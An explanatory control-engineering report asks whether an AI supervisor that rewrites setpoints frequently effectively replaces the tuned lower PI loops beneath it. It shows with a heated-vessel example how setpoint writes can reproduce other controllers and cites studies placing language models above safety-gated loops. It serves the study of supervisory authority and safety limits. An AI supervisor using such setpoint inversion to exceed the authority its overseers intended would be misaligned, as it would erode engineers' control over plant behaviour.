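# Whether frequently rewritten setpoints amount to a new controller policy

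## Setpoints, lower loops and the claim to be tested

A setpoint is the target value toward which a controller drives a measured quantity, such as 60 °C in a tank, 4 bar in a steam drum or a certain angle for a robot's elbow. In supervisory control, one system chooses the setpoints while simpler controllers underneath it move the heaters, valves and motors. Human operators have long chosen the setpoints. Optimisation programs took over part of this work in chemical plants, and engineers are now trying out language models and other AI systems in the same role.

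Such an AI system nominally only sets targets for the plant, and equipment that engineers have already tuned and tested brings the plant to those targets. A critic can argue that if the system rewrites its setpoints every few seconds, over a wide range and for many controllers at once, it may in effect be running its own controller, even though the lower controllers' code is unchanged.

### A heated vessel

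In a stirred vessel of liquid with an electric heater and a thermometer, the thermometer reading is the measurement. The heater is the actuator, the part that physically acts on the process, and the percentage of full power sent to it is the actuator command. Lecture notes from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, use y for the measurement, u for the actuator command and r for the setpoint. The difference r − y is the error. A controller calculates the actuator command from the error, the heater changes the temperature, and the cycle repeats with the new thermometer reading. A disturbance is any outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as a sudden inflow of cold liquid.

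The output of a proportional-integral (PI) controller is the sum of two terms. The proportional term is the present error times a fixed number, the gain. The integral term adds up past errors. *Integral action*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, explains that a constant error produces a constant correction from a purely proportional controller and a growing one from a PI controller. The growing correction removes lasting offsets. For example, heater power keeps rising until the liquid reaches 60 °C, even though heat leaks through the walls. A PID controller adds a third term for how fast the error is changing. A lower loop is one of these controllers together with its one measurement and one actuator.

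### The example loop

Suppose that one extra percentage point of heater power, left on for good, eventually warms the liquid by one degree, and that the liquid covers about 63 percent of that degree in the first 100 seconds. Control engineers write this vessel as

plant = 1/(100s + 1).

The s in 1/(Ts + 1) comes from the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebra. The expression describes a system that responds gradually. When the input changes to a new value and stays there, the output covers 63 percent of the change in T seconds and eventually all of it.

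The controller has a gain of 5 and an integral time of 100 seconds:

u(t) = 5 × [ e(t) + (1/100) ∫ e dt ], where e = r − y.

The heater gets 5 points of power at once for each degree of error, and another 5 points for every 100 seconds that a one-degree error lasts. In s-notation the controller is 5(100s + 1)/(100s). Multiplied by the plant, the bracket cancels and 1/(20s) remains. Feeding the measurement back turns any such product L into L/(1 + L), which here gives

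measurement = 1/(20s + 1) × setpoint.

The temperature therefore reaches a new setpoint fully, covering 63 percent of the distance in 20 seconds, the closed-loop time constant. This is five times faster than the vessel would respond on its own, because the controller temporarily drives the heater harder than the new temperature requires. If the setpoint rises by 10 degrees, the heater command jumps by 50 points, then falls towards the 10 extra points needed to keep the vessel at the higher temperature. After 20 seconds the temperature has risen 6.3 degrees and the heater is still about 25 points above its starting level.

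The same loop responds differently to disturbances. If cold feed starts removing as much heat as 10 points of heater power provide, an uncontrolled vessel cools by 10 degrees. With the loop running, the temperature falls by only about 1.3 degrees over some 40 seconds, then takes several minutes to recover.

The settings follow lambda tuning, in which the engineer picks the closed-loop time constant and computes the gain and integral time from it. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) gives a modified rule that would shorten the integral time here to 80 seconds, to speed up recovery from disturbances of this kind. An integral time of 100 seconds is used because it keeps the algebra exact.

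### Supervisors and layers

Real equipment has more than one loop. The same vessel might have a level controller on its feed valve and a pressure controller on its vent. A supervisor is a system that writes setpoints to one or more lower loops. The *Control Server* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines supervisory control as control in which the output of one controller or program serves as input to others.

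An ordinary process controller can take its setpoint from a person or a supervising computer. Instrumentation Tools, a teaching site on plant instruments, lists three modes. In manual mode, a person sets the actuator command directly. In automatic mode with a local setpoint, the controller sets the command and a person enters the setpoint at the controller's faceplate. In automatic mode with a remote setpoint, the supervising computer sends the setpoint instead. One network cable can carry frequent setpoint changes to many loops and return their measurements, so the computer can adjust the setpoints in response to the plant. *OperAItor* (2026) places an AI agent above eight PI loops that control a chemical process, each recalculating once a minute.

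Plants usually stack several such layers, and the upper ones are slower. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) gives intervals of hours or days for economic decisions about production levels, and seconds for the bottom layer. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, find the same stacking in aircraft, robots, power grids and bacteria, and try to describe it mathematically. Their model has a decision layer that picks goals, a planning layer that turns the goals into a reference trajectory (a setpoint that moves), and a feedback layer that tracks the trajectory, on robots often more than a thousand times a second. The feedback layer also sends the tracking error back up.

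They derive the layers by splitting a single controller. They start with the problem of finding one rule that maps the state of the plant to actuator commands and meets every goal and safety constraint. They then add a discrete plan and a reference trajectory as duplicate variables and require both to agree with the actual state, which leaves the problem equivalent to the original. Relaxing that requirement separates the layers. Planning can now rely on the assumption that the plant stays near the trajectory, and the feedback layer works to keep it there. This replaces one intractable problem with three manageable ones. In their example, a wheeled robot has to visit the centre of a square and then a corner. The planner leaves a margin at the edges, based on the assumption that the feedback layer will keep the robot within 0.05 units of the trajectory.

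On this account the layers are pieces of one policy, and the designer chooses where to divide them. Matni and colleagues also see feedback at every level, since a planner that replans from the latest measured state responds to disturbances too. But their result does not settle how much power the top layer has in a given plant. They assume an exact model without noise, and in a typical form of their tracking law, the actuator command is the sum of a feedforward term computed from the reference and a feedback term computed from the tracking error. A supervisor that can only write a number into a PI controller has fewer ways to influence the actuator.

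### The claim

A policy is a rule that determines the next action from the observations so far. The PI formula above is a policy, and so is a supervisor's rule for choosing setpoints. The composite controller is the supervisor and the lower loops treated as a single rule that maps measurements to actuator commands.

Control authority is the set of plant behaviours that direct actuator commands can produce. For the vessel, this is every temperature history that some sequence of heater powers between 0 and 100 percent can produce. Setpoint authority is the set of behaviours that a supervisor can produce by writing setpoints within its limits. It cannot exceed control authority, because every setpoint acts through the heater. The claim is that setpoint authority grows towards control authority as three things increase.

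The first is frequency, the inverse of the write period, which is the time between successive writes. The write period matters relative to the loop's settling time. The example loop has ample time to settle if writes come once an hour, but not if they come once a second. Engineers call it timescale separation when the supervisor acts much more slowly than the lower loops settle.

Range covers how far the setpoint may move. A range limit bounds the setpoint's value, a step limit bounds how much it can change in one write, and a ramp limit bounds how much it can change per unit of time. In the example loop, each degree of setpoint change immediately moves the heater by 5 points, so a one-degree step limit caps the immediate heater change from a single write at 5 points. Some plants add a reference governor, an algorithm between the supervisor and the loop that alters each requested setpoint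 to keep stated constraints satisfied.

Coupling is the degree to which the supervisor chooses several setpoints together, or to which moving one loop disturbs others. Raising the level setpoint draws cold feed into the vessel, which disturbs the temperature loop even if the temperature setpoint stays the same.

Part of the disagreement over the claim is about the meaning of "control". Skogestad defines control narrowly as using the actuators to counteract disturbances so that measurements stay near their given setpoints. He also defines an "overall control system", which keeps the plant stable and close to its economic optimum, and includes the choice of setpoints. Under the wider definition, every supervisor is part of the controller, so the claim is trivial. The claim is substantive only if it is about what the supervisor can make the plant do.

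*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* allows for a learned component that supplies new control laws to replace parts of the hierarchy. An engineer can find the replacement by comparing the old and new configurations. The claim to be tested is that setpoint writes can have the same effect while leaving the configuration of the lower loops unchanged.

### A changing number is not a changing policy

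The frequency of writes alone cannot determine whether a controller has a new policy. In the ramp-and-soak scheme that Instrumentation Tools describes for a metal-tempering furnace, a computer raises the temperature setpoint at a fixed rate, holds it, and moves it again according to the type of metal. The setpoint may change all afternoon, but the policy stays the same because the computer is following a schedule that someone wrote beforehand and that will be the same tomorrow. NIST's *Controlled Variable* also says that a set point may be constant or variable. Conversely, a supervisor that writes only four times a day may be following a rule that nobody has examined, for instance because its developers retrained it overnight.

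So the question is whose policy governs the actuators. One practical test is to ask which rules an engineer would have to read to predict what the heater will do when cold feed arrives.

### What "a new controller policy" can mean

The weakest reading is that the supervisor chooses only where the plant settles. An operator does this by changing the vessel's setpoint from 50 to 60 °C and then leaving it alone. The PI controller determines the 50-point kick, the 20-second approach and the 1.3-degree dip under cold feed.

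A supervisor can also shape the path between settling points. If it raises the setpoint by 0.1 degrees every second for 100 seconds instead of by 10 degrees at once, the vessel ends up at the same temperature, but the heater peaks at about 18 points above its starting level instead of jumping by 50, and the temperature trails the moving setpoint by up to 2 degrees. This matters because some vessels crack if they heat too fast. However, the ramp does not change the response to disturbances. If cold feed arrives halfway up the ramp, the temperature still falls 1.3 degrees below where it would otherwise have been, because the schedule does not depend on the measured temperature. Skogestad states the general principle that only feedback can change the dynamics of a system, for example by stabilising an unstable process.

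On the strongest reading, the supervisor replaces the rule that determines how the plant responds to disturbances. To do that, it must read measurements and use them to choose the setpoint. Suppose it keeps setting the setpoint to the desired temperature plus the current shortfall. When the vessel is at 59 °C instead of 60, the setpoint becomes 61, the error entering the controller is 2 degrees instead of 1, and the heater responds as if the gain had doubled. If the updates are frequent enough to count as continuous, the temperature dip under cold feed shrinks from 1.3 to about 0.8 degrees. The PI formula alone is no longer enough to predict the heater's output, and under suitable conditions the same method can reproduce a different controller altogether.

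### What an untouched lower loop is worth

Many engineers will find this argument exaggerated, and they have a case. The lower controller's code and tuning have not changed since commissioning. It keeps correcting disturbances between setpoint writes, and it can hold the last setpoint if the supervisor crashes. Most importantly, the supervisor has no direct connection to any actuator. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) says in a figure caption that "the LLM never touches actuators". The language model proposes setpoints for a distillation column, a rate limiter slows the changes, and a fixed layer of ordinary control operates the actuators.

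The same design keeps the lower layer constant so that any difference between the runs with and without the language model must come from the supervisor. The comparison is worth making only if setpoints alone can change how the column behaves.

An unaltered lower loop does not show that the supervisor's role is small. Skogestad's lecture slides at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, list needing no changes during operation among the bottom layer's aims, and the loop can meet that aim whether the supervisor is cautious or reckless. The slides add that handing the actuators to lower loops leaves the layer above with as many degrees of freedom, or quantities it can choose, because each setpoint replaces an actuator command. This counts the quantities but leaves out how far and how fast each may move. If setpoint authority is narrower than control authority, the difference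 has to come from limits on that movement or from what the supervisor can measure.

The usual checks on a lower loop do not establish such limits. *OperAItor* gives a permitted range for each setpoint but warns that staying within it does not guarantee that the process remains inside safe operating limits. Its developers tested the eight loops by changing a setpoint at 5 minutes and restoring it at 125 minutes, and every loop settled without tripping an interlock or a top-priority alarm. Because the test held each new setpoint for two hours, it does not cover a supervisor that writes every minute.

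## How setpoint writes can reproduce another controller

Anyone who knows the PI formula can solve it for the setpoint instead of the heater command. Write the controller of the example loop as u = K(r − y) + I, where K is the gain of 5 and I is the present value of the integral term. To make the heater run at some chosen power u*, a supervisor has to write

r = y + (u* − I)/K.

Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the vessel has settled at 60 °C, which takes 40 percent heater power. The error is zero, so the integral term alone supplies the 40 points. A setpoint of 72 °C adds 5 × 12 = 60 points and immediately puts the heater at full power. A setpoint of 52 °C switches it off. Setpoints between 52 °C and 72 °C cover every power in between, so the supervisor can choose any heater power by writing a temperature.

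A single write gives the chosen power only for a moment. If the supervisor writes 72 °C and stops, the heater is just below 98 percent after one second and at 81 percent after ten, because the PI controller reduces power as the liquid approaches the setpoint. To hold 100 percent, the supervisor has to keep recalculating r from the latest temperature and integral term. The setpoint then rises ahead of the liquid temperature, and after 100 seconds the vessel is at 98 °C and the setpoint at 102 °C. An operator could get the same full power by switching the controller to manual mode and typing in 100 percent, but the supervisor gets it while the controller stays in automatic.

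Control engineers already use this inversion to deal with actuator limits. When a controller's output exceeds what the actuator can deliver, the integral term keeps accumulating error even though the actuator can do no more to reduce it. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate a car whose cruise control meets a six-degree hill. The throttle reaches its limit, the integral term grows until the car is back at its set speed, and the car then overshoots. One remedy is to calculate the setpoint that would have produced the command the actuator delivered, and to update the integral term as if that had been the setpoint. Schwerdtner, Bortoff and colleagues (2019), in *Projection-Based Anti-Windup for Multivariable Control with Heat Pump Application*, call this setpoint the "realizable reference" and apply the method to a simulated heat pump that serves four rooms.

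With several actuators, K becomes a matrix, and the calculation works only if the matrix has an inverse. The controller must also be minimum phase, which means running it backwards does not produce a signal that grows without limit. Schwerdtner and colleagues note that a set of separate PI controllers meets both conditions. *Realizable reference anti-windup implementation for parallel controller structures*, by González Moral, Guerrero and colleagues, applies the same calculation to digital controllers in power converters, dividing by the controller's immediate gain, the factor by which an error changes the output within the same sampling step. In walking robots with joint position controllers, the same inversion gives the joint-angle target that produces a wanted torque.

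### A setpoint that depends on the measurement

The inversion formula has the supervisor decide the heater power from moment to moment. A much simpler rule is enough to change how the loop responds to disturbances. Let the setpoint be

r = r0 + g·y,

with a constant r0 and a number g. The controller C acts on r − y, so the heater command becomes

u = C·(r0 + g·y − y) = C·r0 − (1 − g)·C·y.

The temperature previously affected the heater through C, and now does so through (1 − g) times C. The table applies this to the vessel with a target of 60 °C and the same cold feed as before, equivalent to 10 points of heater power. It assumes practically continuous setpoint writes.

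| Rule for the setpoint | g | Feedback compared with the PI controller | Deepest fall in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = y | 1 | none | 10 °C, with no recovery |
| r = 30 + 0.5y | 0.5 | half | 2.2 °C |
| r = 60 | 0 | the same | 1.3 °C |
| r = 120 − y | −1 | double | 0.8 °C |
| r = 300 − 4y | −4 | five times | 0.35 °C |

The controller's settings are a gain of 5 and an integral time of 100 seconds in every row. The supervisor has not written any tuning parameters, and it does not need to know the existing ones, since 1 − g multiplies whatever is already set.

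A supervisor can end up with such a rule by accident. Suppose its developers want it to keep targets attainable, so it moves the setpoint halfway from 60 °C towards the vessel's current temperature, y. This is the rule r = 30 + 0.5y, which halves the gain, so the cold feed lowers the temperature by 2.2 degrees instead of 1.3.

If g is a filter instead of a number, the supervisor can aim for a particular controller. Setting (1 − g)·C equal to a chosen controller Cnew gives

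g(s) = 1 − Cnew/C.

This makes the response to the measurement the same as it would be under Cnew. To make the response to target changes match too, the supervisor has to pass the target through Cnew/C before adding it.

For example, let Cnew be a purely proportional controller with a gain of 5. Then g(s) is 1/(100s + 1), a smoothing filter. The supervisor repeatedly sets the setpoint to a running average of the measured temperature with a time constant of 100 seconds. Under cold feed, the vessel now settles 1.7 degrees too low, a lasting offset that integral action would normally remove. The integral term is still running, but the supervisor's writes cancel its effect.

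Some engineers use setpoints to change a loop's behaviour on purpose. In *Performance-oriented model learning for data-driven MPC design*, Piga, Forgione and colleagues (2019) put a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly optimises a short forecast, above an ordinary PID controller. The predictive controller can act on the plant only by writing setpoints to the PID controller, and one of its two stated purposes is to improve the PID loop's performance. Its forecast covers the actuator command as well as the measurement, so it chooses setpoints partly for their effect on the actuator. The design does not require the PID controller to stabilise the plant on its own.

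### How far the equivalence reaches

The Youla-Kučera parametrization, a formula for all linear controllers that stabilise a given linear plant, shows how general these examples are. Kučera recounts in *Youla-Kučera Parameterization* that Youla, Bongiorno and Jabr discovered it in the 1970s, and that he discovered it independently. Mirkin (2015), in *Intermittent Redesign of Analog Controllers via the Youla Parameter*, proves a version centred on an existing controller, which suits a supervisor placed above a working loop.

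The construction starts from a plant that is stable under its existing controller K0. Someone adds an extra signal v to the actuator command. A model of the loop predicts what v alone does to the measurement. Subtracting this prediction from the actual measurement leaves the measurement as it would have been without v, with the effects of all disturbances still in it. A filter Q turns this remainder into the next value of v:

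u = K0·y + v, with v = Q·(y − H·v).

Here H is the loop's response to v, and K0 includes the minus sign of the feedback. The remainder excludes the effect of v, so the filter does not close a second feedback loop, and any stable filter leaves the whole system stable.

Mirkin's lemma also gives the converse, which matters more for the claim about setpoints. Every linear controller that stabilises the plant can take this form for some choice of Q. The existing controller plus one filter can therefore act as any other stabilising linear controller, including one designed without knowledge of K0.

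The lemma assumes that the plant is linear with constant parameters and does not respond instantaneously to its input. It also assumes that the existing controller is linear, has constant parameters and a finite number of internal states, and already stabilises the plant. The formula contains the plant model, so it is exact only if the model is. The lemma covers only linear controllers, so it does not describe everything a nonlinear supervisor such as a neural network could do. Close to a given operating point, though, a smooth rule that turns the current temperature into a setpoint is approximately r0 + g·y.

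Niemann and Stoustrup (1999), in *An Architecture for Implementation of Multivariable Controllers*, use the parametrization to change controllers while a plant is running. They leave K0 in place, express the replacement as a filter Q, and scale Q up gradually from zero. The loop is stable at every stage, which blending the two controllers' outputs directly would not guarantee. They also combine several replacement controllers as a weighted sum of filters and show that, when the weights add up to one, the resulting controller does not depend on K0. K0 can therefore keep running unaltered while its tuning has no influence on how the plant behaves.

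This supports the claim, except that Niemann and Stoustrup add their signal at the actuator command, whereas a supervisor can add one only at the setpoint. The result still applies to the vessel because the supervisor can treat the existing closed loop, 1/(20s + 1), as its plant. That plant is stable, and *Parameterization of Retrofit Controllers* (Sasahara, Ishizaki and Imura, 2019) notes that the formula simplifies to Q/(1 + GQ) for a stable plant G. The rule r = 120 − y corresponds to Q = −(20s + 1)/(20s + 2), a stable filter whose output initially matches the size of a sudden deviation and falls to half that size if the deviation lasts.

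However, no stable Q removes the integral action. Removing it requires g to equal 1 for constant signals, which requires Q to be infinite for those signals. A supervisor that reads only the temperature can therefore make the loop faster, slower or differently shaped, but it cannot safely turn the PI controller into a proportional one. The running-average rule appears to do this, and has a hidden defect as a result.

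The same mathematics underlies retrofit control, a method for adding controllers to a network that already works. Sasahara and colleagues define a retrofit controller as an add-on that keeps the network stable whatever its other parts are like, provided that the network was stable before, so the designer needs a model of only one part. When that part is stable by itself, Q must be chosen so that signals from the neighbouring parts do not pass through the add-on and back out to them. *Transient Response Improvement for Interconnected Linear Systems* (2017) adds a retrofit controller on top of an existing one and shows that the combination remains stable.

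In power grids, an add-on called the power system stabilizer acts through a setpoint. It damps oscillations by adding a signal to the reference input of a generator's automatic voltage regulator. In *Modularity-in-Design of Dynamical Network Systems*, Ishizaki, Sasahara and colleagues (2019) study how to upgrade these stabilizers in a standard grid model with 16 generators. They report that a simple method of upgrading them one by one easily destabilises the network, even though each upgrade leaves the existing equipment alone. Their retrofit controllers are guaranteed to avoid this because the condition on Q restricts the add-on.

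### Conditions for the equivalence

The algebra above assumes that the supervisor reads and writes continuously. Mirkin explains that when a controller is sampled, its output can contain no new information about the measurement between samples. Suppose the supervisor follows r = 120 − y but writes only every 20 seconds, and cold feed arrives just after a write. For the next 20 seconds the vessel behaves exactly as it would under the original PI controller, and the temperature falls by 1.1 degrees. The original controller would have let it fall by 1.3 degrees in total, so most of that drop happens before the supervisor can respond.

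Mirkin also shows how to convert any stabilising continuous controller into a sampled one that remains stable, even when the samples come at irregular intervals. His method allows the output stage to produce a changing signal between samples, but a setpoint register holds the last number, so a supervisor cannot use the result unchanged. Delay has a similar effect to slow sampling, because the setpoint responds to an out-of-date temperature. It also limits how strongly the setpoint can react before the loop oscillates.

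How much the supervisor must know about the lower controller depends on what the supervisor is trying to do. It can double the feedback with g = −1 without knowing anything about that controller, but it needs such knowledge to produce a specific heater power. If it assumes a gain of 5 and the actual gain is 4, its setpoint of 72 °C produces 88 percent power instead of 100. In the general construction, errors in the plant model also matter, because the prediction no longer removes the whole effect of v from the remainder. Niemann and Stoustrup show that a feedback loop then forms between the filter and the model error, and that this loop must also be stable.

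Vermillion, Menezes and Kolmanovsky (2013), in *Stable Hierarchical Model Predictive Control Using an Inner Loop Reference Model*, study a design in which an outer controller writes targets to an inner loop and uses a model of how that loop should respond. They work out how much mismatch between the loop and the model is tolerable. Unlike earlier stability proofs, theirs does not require the inner loop to settle between writes. Near the operating point, the system is stable if the product of two gains is less than one: the gain from mismatch to the targets, and the gain from the targets back to mismatch. They cite flight control and thermal management as applications where the inner loop is not much faster than the outer one. However, their inner loop is designed to match the model, while a supervisor added to an existing plant must work with the loop already there.

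The permitted setpoint range must also be wide enough to reproduce the other controller's output. From a steady state at 60 °C, if the range were 55 to 65 °C, the supervisor's first write could set the heater anywhere between 15 and 65 percent. To hold full power for 100 seconds, the setpoint would need to reach 102 °C.

The heater saturates at 0 and 100 percent. As Åström and Murray explain, the feedback loop is broken while an actuator is at its limit, because the measurement no longer affects the actuator. The linear formulas therefore fail during saturation. But direct commands to the heater are subject to the same limits, so saturation does not make setpoint authority narrower than control authority. The supervisor must still account for saturation when estimating the integral term, I, which may keep growing or be reset by an anti-windup scheme.

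Measurement noise affects the heater more as the feedback gets stronger. A thermometer error of 0.1 degrees immediately moves the heater by half a point under the original controller and by a full point under r = 120 − y. Setting r = y is meant to remove the feedback entirely, but the noise cancels only if the supervisor and the controller use the same reading at the same time. Otherwise the heater receives five times the difference between the two readings.

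Small differences of this kind make the running-average rule unsafe. The rule does not include the figure of 60 °C, which is preserved only through the integral term, and that happened to be at 40 points when the supervisor took over. If the supervisor's reading is consistently 0.1 degrees higher than the controller's, for instance because of a rounding convention, the setpoint stays slightly too high and the integral term keeps accumulating. The vessel then warms by 3 degrees an hour, and neither layer corrects this.

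The drift disappears if the supervisor can also read the integral term, or calculate it from the heater command. It then writes r = 68 − I/5. This gives the same proportional control, but a growing integral term now lowers the setpoint, which stops the growth. When the existing controller is not itself stable, as with integral action, Mirkin's general formula also uses the controller's internal state and adds a signal to it. One additional reading can therefore widen setpoint authority, even if the limits on writing stay the same.

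### Where the setpoint enters the controller

Piga and colleagues give a compact expression for the path from setpoint to actuator: the controller times one minus the closed-loop response. For the example loop this is

C × (1 − 1/(20s + 1)) = (100s + 1)/(20s + 1).

The immediate gain is 100/20 = 5 and the final gain is 1. These match the 50-point jump and the 10 points that remain after a 10-degree setpoint change.

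Many PID controllers reduce the setpoint's weight in the proportional term. Åström and Murray describe setpoint weighting, in which the proportional term acts on βr − y, with β usually between 0 and 1, while the integral term still acts on r − y. In their cruise-control example, β = 1 makes the car overshoot its new speed and pushes the throttle close to its limit at the start. With β = 0 there is no overshoot and the throttle moves much less, so the ride is more comfortable. The choice of β does not affect the response to load disturbances or measurement noise.

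With β = 0, the setpoint acts only through the integral term, and the path from setpoint to heater in the example loop becomes

1/(20s + 1).

The immediate gain is now zero. After a 10-degree setpoint change, the heater rises smoothly towards its 10 extra points, and the temperature takes about two minutes, instead of 20 seconds, to cover 63 percent of the change. Cold feed still lowers the temperature by 1.3 degrees. So this loop rejects disturbances as well as the original, but a supervisor has much less influence over its heater.

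The inversion formula no longer works as written, because it would divide by an immediate gain of zero. To raise the heater by 50 points within ten seconds, the supervisor would have to hold the setpoint about 125 degrees above the measured temperature. With β = 1, a 10-degree setpoint change produced the same increase immediately. Doubling the feedback is also harder, because the supervisor can no longer change the proportional term directly through the setpoint. It has to write r = r0 − y − 100·(dy/dt), which depends on how fast the temperature is changing. If noise makes two readings one second apart differ by 0.1 degrees, this rule moves the setpoint by 10 degrees.

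A supervisor with unlimited range and perfect measurements could still bypass these limits. In practice, though, β = 0 makes an ordinary limit on the setpoint's range far more effective. If the setpoint can be at most 20 degrees above the measured temperature, the integral term can raise the heater output by at most one point per second, however often the supervisor writes. With β = 1, the same range limit allows an immediate jump to full power.

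In the generators that Ishizaki and colleagues study, two reference inputs on the same machine differ in a similar way. The voltage regulator's reference acts fast enough to damp the oscillations that follow a short circuit. The mechanical power reference acts over a few seconds, which they consider too slow for that job. The number of setpoints a supervisor may write is therefore a poor measure of how much control it has.

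### Human operators write setpoints too

One might object that this argument applies equally to human operators. It would make every operator a controller, yet nobody concludes that operators have replaced the plant's controllers, so the argument seems too broad.

The argument applies to operators. An operator who raises the setpoint whenever the vessel runs cold provides feedback in the ordinary sense, as *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) defines it. That operator follows a rule with a negative g and is part of the composite controller.

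An operator differs in how well they meet the conditions for the equivalence. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* describes a typical process plant as having 500 to 10,000 loops and one control room. An operator who changed one setpoint every ten seconds, without a break, would return to each of 500 loops every 83 minutes. The example loop recovers from cold feed long before that, so the PI controller handles the disturbance alone and the operator decides only where the loop settles.

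The answer can be different for a slower process. If a large tank takes half a day to respond, an operator who checks it every half hour and corrects the setpoint each time may well determine how it recovers from a disturbance. By the same test, an AI supervisor that reviews the 500 loops every hour has about as much influence on their response to disturbances as the operator does. If it writes to every loop each second, using a fresh reading each time, it can change that response in all of them.

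## How often setpoints may change, and what they may respond to

The example loop has a closed-loop time constant of 20 seconds. If the supervisor writes a new setpoint every T seconds, the fraction of a setpoint change still unfinished at the next write is exp(−T/20).

| Write period | Change unfinished at the next write | Setpoint rise that warms the vessel by 1 °C before the next write |
|---|---|---|
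| 300 s | about 0 | 1.0 °C |
| 60 s | 5 percent | 1.05 °C |
| 20 s | 37 percent | 1.6 °C |
| 5 s | 78 percent | 4.5 °C |

A supervisor that writes every 300 seconds picks resting points and leaves the approach to the PI controller.

When the supervisor writes a setpoint every 5 seconds, the vessel never reaches one before the next arrives. Its temperature is a weighted average of past setpoints, in which the latest three count for 22, 17 and 13 percent, starting with the most recent. The supervisor can still choose the temperature at every write by exaggerating each change, as in the last column. It sets 60 points on the temperature curve in five minutes, while the slow supervisor sets one. It therefore determines the overall course of the temperature, and the PI controller determines only how the temperature moves between those points.

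The table describes only setpoint changes. Recovery from cold feed is slower because it also depends on the vessel's time constant of 100 seconds. If a supervisor writes once a minute and cold feed arrives just after a write, then by the next write the last setpoint change will be 95 percent complete, but the vessel will still be 1.2 degrees too cold. If the supervisor takes that reading into account, it influences the rest of the recovery. How much the supervisor leaves to the lower loop therefore also depends on what it responds to and how strongly.

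### The speed ratio between layers

Process engineers have a rule of thumb for cascades, in which one controller's output is another's setpoint. Skogestad recommends that the upper layer's closed-loop time constant be at least 4 times the lower layer's, and preferably 10 times. In the example loop, the upper layer should therefore take at least 80 seconds, and preferably 200, to make 63 percent of a correction. At ratios of about 3 or less, the two layers start to interact and resonate.

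He justifies the figure of 4 in two ways. After four time constants the lower loop has covered 98 percent of a setpoint change, so the upper layer can treat the change as complete. The other argument considers both layers together. If the upper layer moves the setpoint at a rate proportional to the remaining error, the motion of the whole system follows from

τ1·τ2·s² + τ1·s + 1 = 0,

where τ1 is the time constant of the upper layer and τ2 that of the lower loop. The system avoids oscillation only if both solutions are real numbers, which requires τ1/τ2 to be at least 4.

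A ratio of 10 leaves room for the plant to change. If deposits on the heater halve its effect, the time constant of the example loop doubles to 40 seconds. A ratio of 10 then falls to 5, while a ratio of 4 falls to 2.

The rule limits how fast the upper layer corrects errors, not how often it writes. A supervisor that writes every second and moves the setpoint by one eightieth of the error each time has a time constant of about 80 seconds, so it meets the minimum ratio. One that writes every 20 seconds and moves the setpoint by the whole error has a ratio of about 1, which is below the minimum. Frequent writes can break the timescale separation, but small steps can preserve it.

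A supervisor responsible for a limit may act too slowly to keep the system within it. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (Dirza, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2024) tests designs in which a coordinator sits above several local controllers that share a scarce resource. The tests use a simulated residential energy hub and a laboratory rig that imitates subsea oil wells drawing on a common supply of lift gas. In one design, the coordinator raises or lowers a price for the resource and is at least five times slower than the local controllers, so total consumption can exceed the limit until the price adjusts. In another, a fast local controller takes over whenever consumption exceeds the limit, and the slow layer handles only economic optimization.

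### A proven limit on the supervisor's gain

The rule of thumb comes from a calculation with two simple loops. *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit that also covers nonlinear plants with many inputs. Its supervisor is an optimiser designed to minimise a quantity such as energy use plus a penalty for poor product. The optimiser continuously moves the plant's inputs in the direction that reduces this quantity most steeply, which it calculates from the plant's measured state. The plant must already be stable, either on its own or because a fast controller stabilises it. In this report's terms, the inputs are setpoints and the fast controllers are the lower loops.

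The supervisor's gain, ε, is the speed at which it moves the setpoints for a given slope of the cost. Hauswirth and colleagues show that the plant and the optimiser together are stable if

ε < γ/(ζL).

Two of the symbols refer to a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from its settled state at the present setpoints. The function is zero in that state and grows roughly with the square of the distance from it.

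- γ describes how quickly the plant settles. While the setpoints stay constant, the Lyapunov function falls at a rate of at least γ times the squared distance.
- ζ describes how much a setpoint change unsettles the plant. It bounds the change in the Lyapunov function per unit of setpoint movement, relative to the present distance.
- L describes how sensitive the supervisor is to measurements. It bounds the change in the calculated slope when the measured state changes by one unit.

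A plant that settles quickly thus allows a higher gain, and a supervisor that reacts strongly to measurements needs a lower one.

For the example loop, the Lyapunov function is half the squared difference between temperature and setpoint, with γ = 1/20 and ζ = 1. If the objective is to minimize half the squared distance from 60 °C, L is 1. The limit is then 0.05 per second, so the supervisor may raise the setpoint by up to 0.05 degrees per second for each degree that the vessel is too cold. This gives a speed ratio of 1, well below the 4 in the rule of thumb. The theorem guarantees only that the temperature eventually settles, and at the limit the temperature overshoots a new target by 16 percent.

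Keeping the gain below the limit is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and how far the gain can safely exceed the limit varies by plant. Hauswirth and colleagues simulated two randomly generated linear plants, each with 20 state variables and 5 inputs. The first became unstable at gains above about 10 times the limit. The second became unstable only above about 290 times the limit, although at 200 times it already converged much more slowly than an ideal plant that settles instantly. An engineer who stays below the limit may therefore be giving up a lot of speed, but cannot tell how much from the formula.

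The theorem assumes that the supervisor acts on the current state. Without delay, every positive gain is stable in the simple model of the example loop. With a 10-second delay between reading the state and writing the setpoint, the loop becomes unstable above a gain of 0.107. With a 30-second delay, it becomes unstable above 0.039, which is below the supposedly safe gain of 0.05. If a supervisor takes half a minute to produce a setpoint, the engineer has to include the delay in the calculation.

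L must also be finite. This rules out a supervisor that raises the setpoint half a degree whenever the vessel is too cold and lowers it half a degree whenever the vessel is too warm. Even a tiny error triggers a full step, so the temperature keeps oscillating around the target.

*Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit for supervisors that write at intervals, as real ones do. One of its simulated plants covers a fixed fraction of the distance to its input at each step, as the example loop does between writes. If a supervisor corrects the setpoint at each write by a fraction of the previous temperature error, the paper's formula guarantees stability for fractions up to about 0.11 with writes every 5 seconds, and up to 0.5 with writes every 300 seconds. The actual limit for the example loop is 1 in both cases, so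 this guarantee is also conservative.

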